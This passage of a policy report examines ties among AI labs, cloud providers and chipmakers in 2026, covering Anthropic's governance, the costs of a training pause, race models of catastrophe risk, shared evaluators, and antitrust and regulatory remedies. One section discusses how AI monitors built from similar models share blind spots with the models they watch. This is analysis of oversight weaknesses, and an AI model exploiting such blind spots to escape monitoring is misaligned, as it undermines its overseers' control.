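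Anthropic's board has unusual legal freedom to put safety before profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. But if the Long-Term Benefit Trust disagreed with management about a training run, it would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. A run can last weeks or months, so this could be quick enough, but only if the trustees heard about the problem early.

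Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The OpenAI board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he soon returned, which suggests that formal powers can be weaker than they look.

Investors without votes can influence a company mainly through money. If a pause made Anthropic miss the targets attached to Google's and Amazon's promised funding, Anthropic could lose some of that money or receive it late, so these terms may discourage a pause.

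A supplier could switch off its machines, but that might breach its contract. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled except for serious, uncorrected violations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). SpaceX can leave more easily, but because of its notice period, the first of its agreements can't end before about late April 2027. A training run could easily finish before then. Labs save their progress as they train, so Anthropic might be able to resume an interrupted run on another supplier's machines if the chips were compatible.

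The US government halted access to Anthropic's models much faster than that. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. Some US organisations regained Mythos about two weeks later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of American export controls directly on AI models.

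The order reached a US lab through the lab's foreign users and staff, so the government did not need a cloud provider to enforce it. This shows that export law can affect domestic AI companies more than its usual application to chips would suggest. But the order concerned access to models Anthropic had already trained. A similar restriction might hinder training by keeping foreign researchers away from a model, but it would not give the government a general power to stop a training run.

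### What a pause costs

One of Anthropic's guaranteed contracts gives a rough idea of what idle machines cost. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Assume that:

- Anthropic owes only the minimum, and its cost is spread evenly over the ten years, or 3,653 days.
- The pause stops all training, research and internal use, but Claude continues to serve customers.
- Those activities take up 66% of the Amazon capacity, the minimum share that Tom's Hardware estimated for Anthropic's compute as a whole in the first half of 2026.

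The minimum comes to $30.1 million a day, of which about $20 million would be idle during a pause. A 14-day pause like OpenAI's in August would leave about $280 million of Amazon capacity unused. A 90-day pause would leave $1.8 billion unused, or 1.4% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. Because capacity arrives gradually, the true figure would probably be lower in the early years and higher later. SpaceX's machines will cost much more, about $102 million a day once it has delivered them all.

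Under its take-or-pay terms, Anthropic would pay no penalty for pausing, but it also wouldn't save money as a lab renting by the hour would. It could even earn money during a short pause if it used the idle machines to serve unmet demand. In the first half of 2026, it took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. But not every training chip is suitable for serving customers, and Anthropic might not find enough of them at once. If the pause also covered use of the models, as part of OpenAI's did, Anthropic couldn't earn money this way.

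The larger drawback of safety measures is probably falling behind rivals. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a long delay in releasing a new model could quickly affect sales.

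Anthropic supports slowing down only if others do too. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company called it "good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Its proposal depended on agreement among its global peers and a way to enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but won't slow its development alone. Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy earlier that year, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

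A model by the economist Li Gan explains why a lab might take that position. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Moving fast also makes a catastrophe more likely, but each lab takes account only of its own share of the loss. A lab therefore accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

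Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs and Gan's other values, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that binds every lab, the threshold is only r, or 0.25%.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If one lab alone slows down as much as the rule requires, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less of the benefit.

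These percentages aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. He could not fit the model when he assumed a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The scenario is more useful for showing why one lab's restraint can achieve little than for showing how dangerous frontier AI is.

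A lab that pauses alone may also be tempted to take more risks when it resumes. In the race game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to whether their opponents had acted unsafely. The stakes in the game were far lower than those a lab's managers face, but managers who fear losing their lead may respond similarly.

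### Whether shared ownership slows the race

If a lab owns part of its rival, it loses less when the rival wins the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple way to estimate how much this might improve safety.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by being less careful. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

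Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = μ / (en)

as long as that is below 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If a team that cares only about money owns a fraction β of a rival, it recovers that fraction of what it would lose to the rival, so its enmity falls from e to (1 − β)e. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would reduce an enmity of 1 to 0.866. The table assumes that every team's enmity falls equally and sets μ at 1, which means that maximum capability helps a team in the race as much as abandoning all precautions does.

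| Number of teams | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.866 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 | 75% | 71% |

Having labs hold stakes in each other helps, but having one fewer team helps more. The labs would also benefit from these stakes. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same model to firms, each of three labs would expect a payoff of 0.16 with the lower enmity from the stakes, compared with 0.11 without it. Some of that gain comes from avoiding disasters, and some from being paid when a rival wins.

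Google has a disclosed stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic has none in Google. Solving the model again with lower enmity for only one of the two teams gives a risk of about 45%, so a one-sided stake still provides more than half the benefit of a mutual one. In the model, Google becomes more careful, which makes Anthropic more likely to win. Anthropic then has more to lose from a disaster, so it becomes slightly more careful too.

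This works only because Google runs a competing lab. Amazon has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and as a shareholder it would much prefer either one succeeding to both racing into a disaster. But Anthropic's managers have no disclosed stake in OpenAI, so Amazon's stakes do not reduce their hostility toward it. Amazon's shares also give it little say at either lab, so to influence their safety decisions it would have to use something else, such as its position as a supplier.

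Labs can also be hostile to each other for reasons other than money. In February 2026, Elon Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil", and by May SpaceX was renting an entire data centre to Anthropic. The rent gives SpaceX a reason to want Anthropic to stay in business, but it may not change how Musk would feel about losing the race to Anthropic. A lab that believed a competitor would handle powerful AI badly might race just as hard even if it owned half of that competitor.

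In Gan's model, weakening the commercial contest by halving κ increases the time three labs take from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But Google's stake in Anthropic would reduce its gain from beating Anthropic by only about a seventh, and would not affect its rivalry with OpenAI. Shared ownership at current levels therefore seems to weaken competition only slightly.

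Suppliers can also affect the race through what they know. If every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows every team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, shrinking the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers safety from 0.6 to 0.2. *Information Hazards in AI Races* similarly finds that learning about rivals can reduce risk if they turn out to be far apart, or increase it if they are close. A cloud provider that sees several labs' computing plans may be able to tell its own lab how close its rivals are. When the leading models are close in ability, that knowledge would probably make the race more dangerous.

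### Shared tests and shared mistakes

Labs can fail together even if none owns another. Suppose three labs have the same dangerous flaw, and an evaluator misses it 10% of the time. If each lab has its own independent evaluator, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the labs share one evaluator and one test, the chance is 10%. The average number of misses is the same, but a shared evaluator misses the flaw at all three labs at once, so no lab can warn the others.

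Accounts of separate incidents at Meta and Google in 2026 both named the same test contractor, Irregular. This shows that two labs can depend on one contractor without any known shareholding between them, though it doesn't establish that Irregular was at fault or that the incidents had the same cause. The labs probably share evaluators because few organisations can test frontier models, and that shortage would remain even if Google sold its stake in Anthropic.

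Sharing an evaluator has advantages too. An evaluator that discovers a new kind of failure at one lab can look for it at the next, if its contracts allow, whereas separate evaluators might each need to discover it. A regulator can also check one evaluator's methods more thoroughly than those of ten. The danger is greatest when every lab relies on the same test and nobody tries to prove it wrong.

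AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

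Labs increasingly use models to supervise models. OpenAI's monitoring system passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. If the investigator has the same blind spot as the model it monitors, it may approve actions it should catch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports a related problem in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Buying the investigator from another lab may therefore help less than it seems to.

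The most likely causes are similar training data and methods, which labs would have even without shared investors. Partnerships could also contribute, because a cloud provider that trains its own models on its partner's outputs may pick up the partner's errors. The provider would need a licence to do this, but it wouldn't need to own shares in the partner. Researchers could try to isolate the effect of ownership by comparing pairs of labs with and without ownership ties, matched for ability, training methods and access to each other's outputs, but the comparison would be weak because there are so few frontier labs.

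### Political influence and concentrated power

Financial ties between companies may give a government reasons not to act. If regulators halted one lab's work for six months, its suppliers could lose sales, its investors could lose paper wealth, and lenders might worry about the chips they had financed. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives. A long safety pause could cause a smaller version of this, so officials might hesitate to order one for fear of wider financial damage, as they do when deciding whether to close a large bank.

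A lab whose partners include several of the world's largest companies can also expect more lobbying on its behalf, because more companies have reasons to support it. Such lobbying is ordinary and lawful, and Amazon's trade group did it during the UK review of the Anthropic partnership.

Having Amazon and Google as shareholders has not reliably protected Anthropic from government action. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a risk to national security supply chains after it refused to drop limits on military use of its technology. Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Hindustan Times reports that the company won one case and lost a narrower one, and that both sides are appealing. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models.

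The Pentagon dispute also shows why a chokepoint isn't always good for safety. A government that can stop a lab can use that power to demand fewer safeguards as well as more. A lab with several suppliers and investors may find it easier to resist either kind of demand. Sam Altman raised a related concern after OpenAI held talks with the government and then limited the release of GPT-5.6. He supported extensive testing but didn't like officials choosing a company's customers.

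Power inside the labs is more concentrated than their ownership. Thousands of investors can profit from Anthropic, while seven founders control most of the general vote and management judges whether each model is safe enough to release. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats the concentration of power as a risk in itself, even if no AI system misbehaves. It also warns that responsibility for such risks can spread across so many actors that the ordinary ways of holding people accountable stop working. After an accident, a lab might blame its test contractor, a cloud provider might say it only rented out machines, and an investor might point out it had no vote.

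### Whether a few connected firms are easier to supervise

A field with few labs has real advantages for a supervisor. Five labs make ten pairs that have to trust each other, whereas ten labs make 45. Inspectors can get to know each company's systems, and senior managers can all meet in one room. Both race models mostly favour a small field. In Gan's, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. (Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions: when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk.)

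Existing business relationships can also make cooperation easier. After the June restrictions, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The companies were already working together on cyber defence. A shared scale could help them respond consistently, but any error in it would affect them all.

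It is harder to attribute this cooperation to ownership. Microsoft took part even though it had at most a tiny stake in Anthropic at the listing. Altman and Musk also supported Dario Amodei's September call for a coordinated slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), though neither of their companies has a disclosed stake in Anthropic. The small number of labs probably helped more than the ownership ties between them.

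Labs' use of many compute suppliers makes oversight harder. A supervisor may have only a handful of labs to inspect, but verifying how much compute just one of them uses could mean collecting records from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai. Some of these companies also operate in countries with different laws. The leading Chinese developers are not among these labs, so cooperation among American labs would leave out some of the competitors they worry about.

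Agreeing on pace is much harder than agreeing on a scale for jailbreaks. A lab gives up little by describing a weakness in the same terms as its rivals, but if it slows down and they don't, it may lose customers it can't win back. The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't limit speed, and Gan concludes that it would leave the race in his model as fast as before.

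## Rules aimed at the ties between firms

Governments could respond to the ties between labs, cloud providers and chipmakers in many ways, from making companies publish their deals to breaking companies up. The milder rules require less money and time from labs, but they leave more of the ties in place.

Google and Anthropic are a useful test case because they have almost every kind of tie. Google owns about 13.3% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $147 billion at the offering price, and has offered Anthropic up to $10 billion more. Anthropic must buy at least $121.3 billion of computing capacity from Google by July 2033. Google also resells Claude and sells Gemini, which competes with it.

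| Rule | Tie it acts on | Who could impose it | Effect on Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | None directly | Securities regulators, legislatures | Alphabet might have to name Anthropic and describe the main terms |
| Cumulative review | Everything linking two firms | Competition authorities, mostly with new powers | An authority could reopen the whole relationship as it grew |
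| Lower thresholds | Shareholdings | Legislatures | Google would have to report its stake and might have to wait for approval |
| Suits over partial acquisitions | Shareholdings | US courts | A court could order Google to sell |
| Ban on shared directors | Board seats | US courts | None, since Google has no seat |
| Information barriers | Confidential data | Authorities, usually in a settlement | The Gemini team couldn't see Anthropic's data |
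| Exclusivity bans | Contract terms | Authorities, courts, legislatures | Little, since Anthropic already deals with Google's rivals |
| Equal access | Supply of cloud and chips | Legislatures, and regulators for designated firms | Google would have to offer other labs similar terms |
| Separation | One firm's ownership of several layers | Legislatures, or courts after finding a violation | Alphabet would have to part with its cloud, Gemini or its Anthropic shares |

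### Publishing stakes and supply terms

Disclosure lets authorities and investors see which contracts exist, though it doesn't change them. Anthropic's prospectus provided this information for one lab at one point in time. Its partners disclose much less in their own accounts, and Alphabet doesn't even name Anthropic.

Four US senators, two from each party, introduced a bill on 19 November 2026 that could change this. Their AUDIT AI Act would require public companies outside finance to identify the entities and arrangements that fund their AI infrastructure, including leases and guarantees, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, could add ownership stakes and major counterparties to the list. The SEC would have 180 days to write the rules, according to Faisal's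 *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (2026).

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. The bill wouldn't apply to a private lab such as OpenAI, but Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia might have to report some of their ties to OpenAI.

The SEC can already punish misleading statements. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, warned in October that the agency was watching what companies tell investors about AI, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus as the Limits of AI Bubble* (2026). The article advises companies that invest in their own customers to consider whether they have explained the arrangement properly. Alphabet, which has invested in its customer Anthropic, is one such company. But securities law protects Alphabet's shareholders, who may care little about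 a consultation right that would interest a competition authority.

The paperwork costs little next to the sums involved. Publishing prices is riskier, because if Amazon knew what Google charged Anthropic, it would know how little it needed to undercut Google. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that ready-mixed concrete prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year after Denmark's competition authority began publishing them in 1993. Companies could instead file their prices confidentially with a regulator, but outside researchers would then learn nothing from them.

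### Reviewing ties together, and reviewing smaller stakes

In a cumulative review, an authority would examine all the ties between two companies, no matter when they agreed to them. Vaithyanathan argues that this would let authorities step in while a lab's dependence on its backers was still forming. The CMA did something similar in 2024, when it weighed all of Google's ties to Anthropic together. It found no material influence, so it could look again only if it thought newer deals had created some.

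A broader law would need a clear trigger. Suppose it required a review whenever a company sold a competing model, owned more than 5% of a lab and supplied more than 25% of its compute. Google meets the conditions on competition and ownership. Whether it meets the one on compute depends on what counts:

- Google has 44% of the minimums that Anthropic guaranteed to the three big clouds.
- Its share is 28% if Broadcom's rent counts too.
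- It is about 18% if every supplier with a published dollar figure counts.

A lab could also escape the rule by adding another supplier, which would make it less dependent on Google but add another tie.

Reviews also take time. The first stage of a British merger review can last 40 working days. Anthropic raised the maximum value of its SpaceX agreements by $36 billion between September and October 2026, so a full review of each step might have taken longer than the time between them. A lab short of computing capacity could lose customers while it waited.

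Lower thresholds would be simpler because they apply to shareholdings alone. The European Commission proposed one in its 2014 white paper *Towards more effective EU merger control*. It would have covered stakes of about 20% in a competitor, supplier or customer, and stakes of 5% or more that came with extra rights, such as a board seat or access to commercially sensitive information. Google's 13.3% stake would have qualified only with such a right, and its consultation rights might have been enough if they gave it sensitive information. The proposal never became law.

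In the United States, Congress would have to extend the filing rules to non-voting shares. The usual 30-day wait would matter little to Anthropic now, but it could hurt a start-up with a month's cash left. Exempting investors that neither supply the lab nor compete with it would spare most venture funds. It would not help a start-up whose only willing investor was a cloud provider, and it would not affect supply contracts.

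### Suing under existing American law

The US government can challenge a minority stake without a new law. Guideline 11 of the 2023 Merger Guidelines explains how the FTC and the Justice Department apply section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans anticompetitive share purchases, to partial ownership. The agencies look at whether the stake lets the buyer influence its rival, gives the buyer less reason to compete, or lets it see confidential information. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept them in force in February 2025.

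Two earlier cases suggest that Google's lack of votes would not be a complete defence. The chemical company du Pont, which sold paint finishes and fabrics to General Motors, bought 23% of the carmaker between 1917 and 1919. The government didn't sue until 1949, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake broke the law. In 1961 it ordered du Pont to sell the shares, rejecting a lower court's plan to let it keep them without the votes. In 2005, a federal appeals court let the government pursue Dairy Farmers of America over its stakes in two competing dairies, even though the cooperative had given up its votes in one of them.

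Sharma argues that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, together with its wish to protect its cloud business, fits Guideline 11 exactly. He calls the FTC's January partnerships report (FTC, 2025) a playbook for such cases. Google's stake in Anthropic fits the concern about incentives even better, because in the earlier example Google gives up roughly $5 of every $100 of profit it wins.

The government would still have to prove that the effect was substantial. For full mergers, the guidelines presume harm if the concentration index rises by more than 100 points in an already highly concentrated market. With four equal labs, Google's stake adds about 84 points to the modified index. If Google and Anthropic each had 30% of the market, the stake would add about 121. The presumption wasn't written for partial stakes, but the comparison suggests that a court could reasonably decide either way.

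In November 2024, after winning a monopoly case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department asked the judge to order Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder for the company to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, citing possible unintended effects on AI, and instead asked for advance notice of future investments.

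A forced sale would do Anthropic less harm today. Google has already paid for its shares, so a sale would take no cash from Anthropic, though it might lose the promised $10 billion. Selling quickly would be hard because the stake is worth more than the roughly $117 billion Anthropic raised from all its November share sales. The buyers would get votes that Google never had, but the founders would keep their 50.1%. The $121.3 billion supply contract would remain.

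Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Sharma argues that it should also stop companies from using board observers to steer a competitor. But Google has neither a director nor a known observer at Anthropic, so neither section 8 nor Sharma's extension would apply. Even a shared director might be lawful, because section 8 exempts companies whose competing sales are less than 2% of their revenue. For Alphabet, that threshold is about $8 billion a year in sales that compete with Anthropic's.

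The FTC's investigation of Microsoft, which began in November 2024, is the closest current case. About a third of the questions in an early demand for information concerned AI, including whether investing in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop competing projects, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. If so, the investment would have reduced competition even if it gave Microsoft no influence over OpenAI.

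More recent reports describe a broader inquiry into how Microsoft sells software. *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals* (Sophia) reports that in early 2026 the FTC questioned at least six of Microsoft's competitors about the company's licensing and its bundling of AI and security products. *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) says the details that emerged in June also concerned licensing and AI features in Microsoft 365. The FTC has announced no charges, and a case about bundling could succeed without changing Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

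Visible conduct also attracts attention from Congress. On 30 November, 37 House Democrats asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate Google's plan to cut off access to its search engine for schools that disable AI for students, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The request does not concern Anthropic.

Some senators want to loosen antitrust law instead. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt in September. *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had sought exemptions so they could agree on limits to development, and that FTC Chair Ferguson questioned whether their requests for safety regulation were sincere. We can't infer from his scepticism whether he would sue over a minority stake, but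 state attorneys general can bring Clayton Act cases without him.

### Information barriers and exclusivity

An information barrier, or firewall, stops one part of a company from passing a customer's secrets to another part. In 2017 the FTC let Broadcom buy Brocade on condition that it protect the confidential information of Cisco, which bought chips from Broadcom and competed with Brocade in network switches. If the FTC sued Google over its stake in Anthropic, it could seek a similar condition in a settlement.

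A barrier at Google could keep Anthropic's usage figures and technical secrets away from the Gemini team. But whoever divides scarce chips between Gemini and Anthropic has to know roughly what both need, and Google's chip designers need to understand how both labs train models. A strict barrier could slow the designers' work and leave Anthropic with chips that suit it less well. A looser one would cause less disruption but be harder for an outsider to check.

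Microsoft's early contracts with OpenAI are the best argument for banning exclusivity, since OpenAI bought from more suppliers as those contracts loosened. Anthropic already buys from Google's competitors and sells through Amazon and Microsoft, so a ban would change little for it. If Anthropic has agreed to price-parity terms with Google, a ban on those might help it more, because it could then offer customers a discount for buying directly.

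Neither rule would cover Google's shares or Anthropic's minimum payments, which can tie a lab to a supplier almost as tightly as an exclusive contract. Banning minimum payments would have a downside for labs, because suppliers use the payments to justify building data centres.

### Equal access to cloud and chips

An equal-access rule would make a supplier serve labs on similar terms whether or not it owns part of them. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues for non-discriminatory access to the inputs AI needs, by analogy with the open standards that let anyone launch a product on the early internet. Without such a rule, a company that controls computing power can decide which models compete. Favouritism through bundling, long contracts or opaque prices is "hard to observe but easy to weaponize".

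Chips can run out, unlike internet standards. Suppose a cloud provider has 100 units of capacity, and labs A, B and C want 80, 60 and 20. Dividing the capacity in proportion to their requests gives them 50, 37.5 and 12.5. But if B claims to need 120, it gets 54.5 and leaves less for the others. Making each lab pay for everything it requests would discourage this, which is one advantage of take-or-pay contracts, but it would also favour labs with plenty of cash.

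Price rules are difficult when the supplier is also a customer. Suppose a chip costs Google $60 to provide and rents for $100. A regulator could make the Gemini team pay $100 too, but the extra $40 would stay inside Alphabet. Google could still price Gemini below what Anthropic, paying $100 per chip, would need to charge to cover its costs. The advantage shrinks during a shortage, because Google could have rented each chip Gemini uses to someone else for $100.

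The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already gives regulators some of these powers. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they miss the law's usual size tests. The Commission called their AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

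On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two people who expected the Commission to confirm the gatekeeper designation within weeks and to add new conditions, which they wouldn't describe. On 4 December, Hale (2026) still treated the designation as a prospect in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

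The DMA limits how gatekeepers can favour their own products, and requires them to make it easier to move data and connect with competing services. It also bars them from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers, much as an information barrier would. But as Vaithyanathan points out, it has no rules on minority stakes or compute agreements. Some proposals would extend it to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on.

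Google's cloud isn't part of the proposed designation, so these duties wouldn't apply to its dealings with Anthropic. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports that Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft has an obvious interest in seeing its competitor regulated, but its complaint is fair when it comes to AI. Google has a smaller share of the world cloud market than Microsoft (14% against 21%), but its contract with Anthropic is far larger.

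A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans fees for switching cloud providers from January 2027. It covers Google too, but it doesn't count early-termination penalties as switching fees, so it would do little for a lab that owed its supplier a large minimum payment.

The UK has relied mainly on voluntary promises. Amazon and Microsoft have dropped data-transfer fees for customers who leave and have begun connecting their data centres to competitors', starting with Google's. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wants them to do more and is keeping a formal cloud investigation under review. The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software, proposing a "strategic market status" designation that would let it set rules for Microsoft's conduct, and will decide by February 2027.

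The trade group CCIA complained that the CMA had set no timetable for dealing with software licences that make it hard to use other clouds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*. CCIA's members include Amazon, which would gain from a quick decision. The British measures would help ordinary businesses switch cloud providers, but they don't require anyone to offer scarce AI chips to a new lab.

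### Separating the layers

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose adapting rules from older industries such as telecommunications and banking. They argue that a few firms hold power within and across the layers of the AI industry, and that governments should use structural separation alongside equal-access rules and public alternatives. Separation leaves a regulator with much less conduct to watch than an equal-access duty does, because the cloud provider has no model of its own to favour.

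Vaithyanathan lists proposals to bar cloud providers from building foundation models and to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Neither is law in any jurisdiction she discusses. Congress could pass such a rule, or a court could order a separation after finding that a company had broken competition law. The DMA also allows structural remedies, but only after repeated violations.

The cloud rule wouldn't necessarily end cross-ownership at Google. If Alphabet kept its cloud and spun off Gemini, it would still own 13.3% of Anthropic and could favour Anthropic's orders over Gemini's. If it kept Gemini and sold the cloud, its stake in Anthropic would still give it a reason to compete less hard. If it gave the new company's shares to its own shareholders, both companies would start with the same owners, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, might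 control both.

A ban on chip designers investing in labs would directly restrict shareholdings between the firms. It would cover Google as well as Nvidia, because Google also designs chips. Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom paid for $23.5 billion of Anthropic's $26 billion private placement in November, so the ban would have blocked at least 90% of it. Anthropic could probably have found most of that money elsewhere, since it raised much more from the public, but a younger lab might not have been able to.

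Separation can also raise prices. In the earlier pricing example, where no customer would pay more than $10, a monopolist with costs of $4 a unit charged $7. If separate monopolists owned the cloud and the model, the cloud would charge the lab $7, and the lab would charge customers $8.50 and sell half as much. Economists call this double marginalisation. The effect would be smaller with several clouds and labs, but it is still a drawback of splitting companies that work efficiently together.

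CSET describes an American precedent from 1956, when the telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications. The settlement opened more than 7,800 patents, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. They attributed the increase to the free patents, so the case is better evidence for making companies share technology than for keeping them out of new industries. However, AT&T's monopoly profits had paid for much of the original research.

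Congress is unlikely to order a separation soon, because the law would need considerable Republican support. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

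### Whether labs needed their backers

Defenders of the partnerships can argue that banning such investments might have left fewer frontier labs. Microsoft backed OpenAI in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and Amazon and Google funded Anthropic when it had little revenue. Ordinary investors might not have paid for training on the same scale.

The emails Sharma uses against Microsoft partly support this defence. Kevin Scott described himself as "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", but Microsoft invested, largely to keep OpenAI on its cloud. An investor with the same doubts and no cloud business to protect might well have refused. The desire to protect that business, which worries Sharma, may therefore have helped create one of the strongest competitors in AI.

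Sharma's best reply is that the public shouldn't have to bear the risk that followed. He wants labs to compete without shared directors, cloud deals tied to equity, or minority stakes that align their interests with their competitors'. If AI companies then lost money, he argues, the losses would fall on those who took the risk. But forcing several large investors to sell at once could cause share prices to fall. A court could reduce that danger by giving them several years to sell.

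CSET's review of research on innovation partly supports both sides. Large companies spend more on research, but smaller ones tend to produce more disruptive inventions. AT&T's laboratories invented an answering machine, but the company kept it off the market for fear of hurting its own business. Some competition encourages innovation, while too much can leave firms with too little profit to pay for it.

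These investments are easiest to justify when a lab is young. xAI reached the frontier without a big cloud provider as its main backer, but few founders have Elon Musk's money. Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, so it no longer depends on Google for capital, although it still needs Google's chips. A rule could let cloud providers invest in new labs but require them to sell their stakes once a lab had listed its shares or reached a certain revenue. Cloud providers might pay less for a stake they would later have to sell, but new labs could still raise money from them.

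## Rules aimed at labs and shared suppliers, whoever owns them

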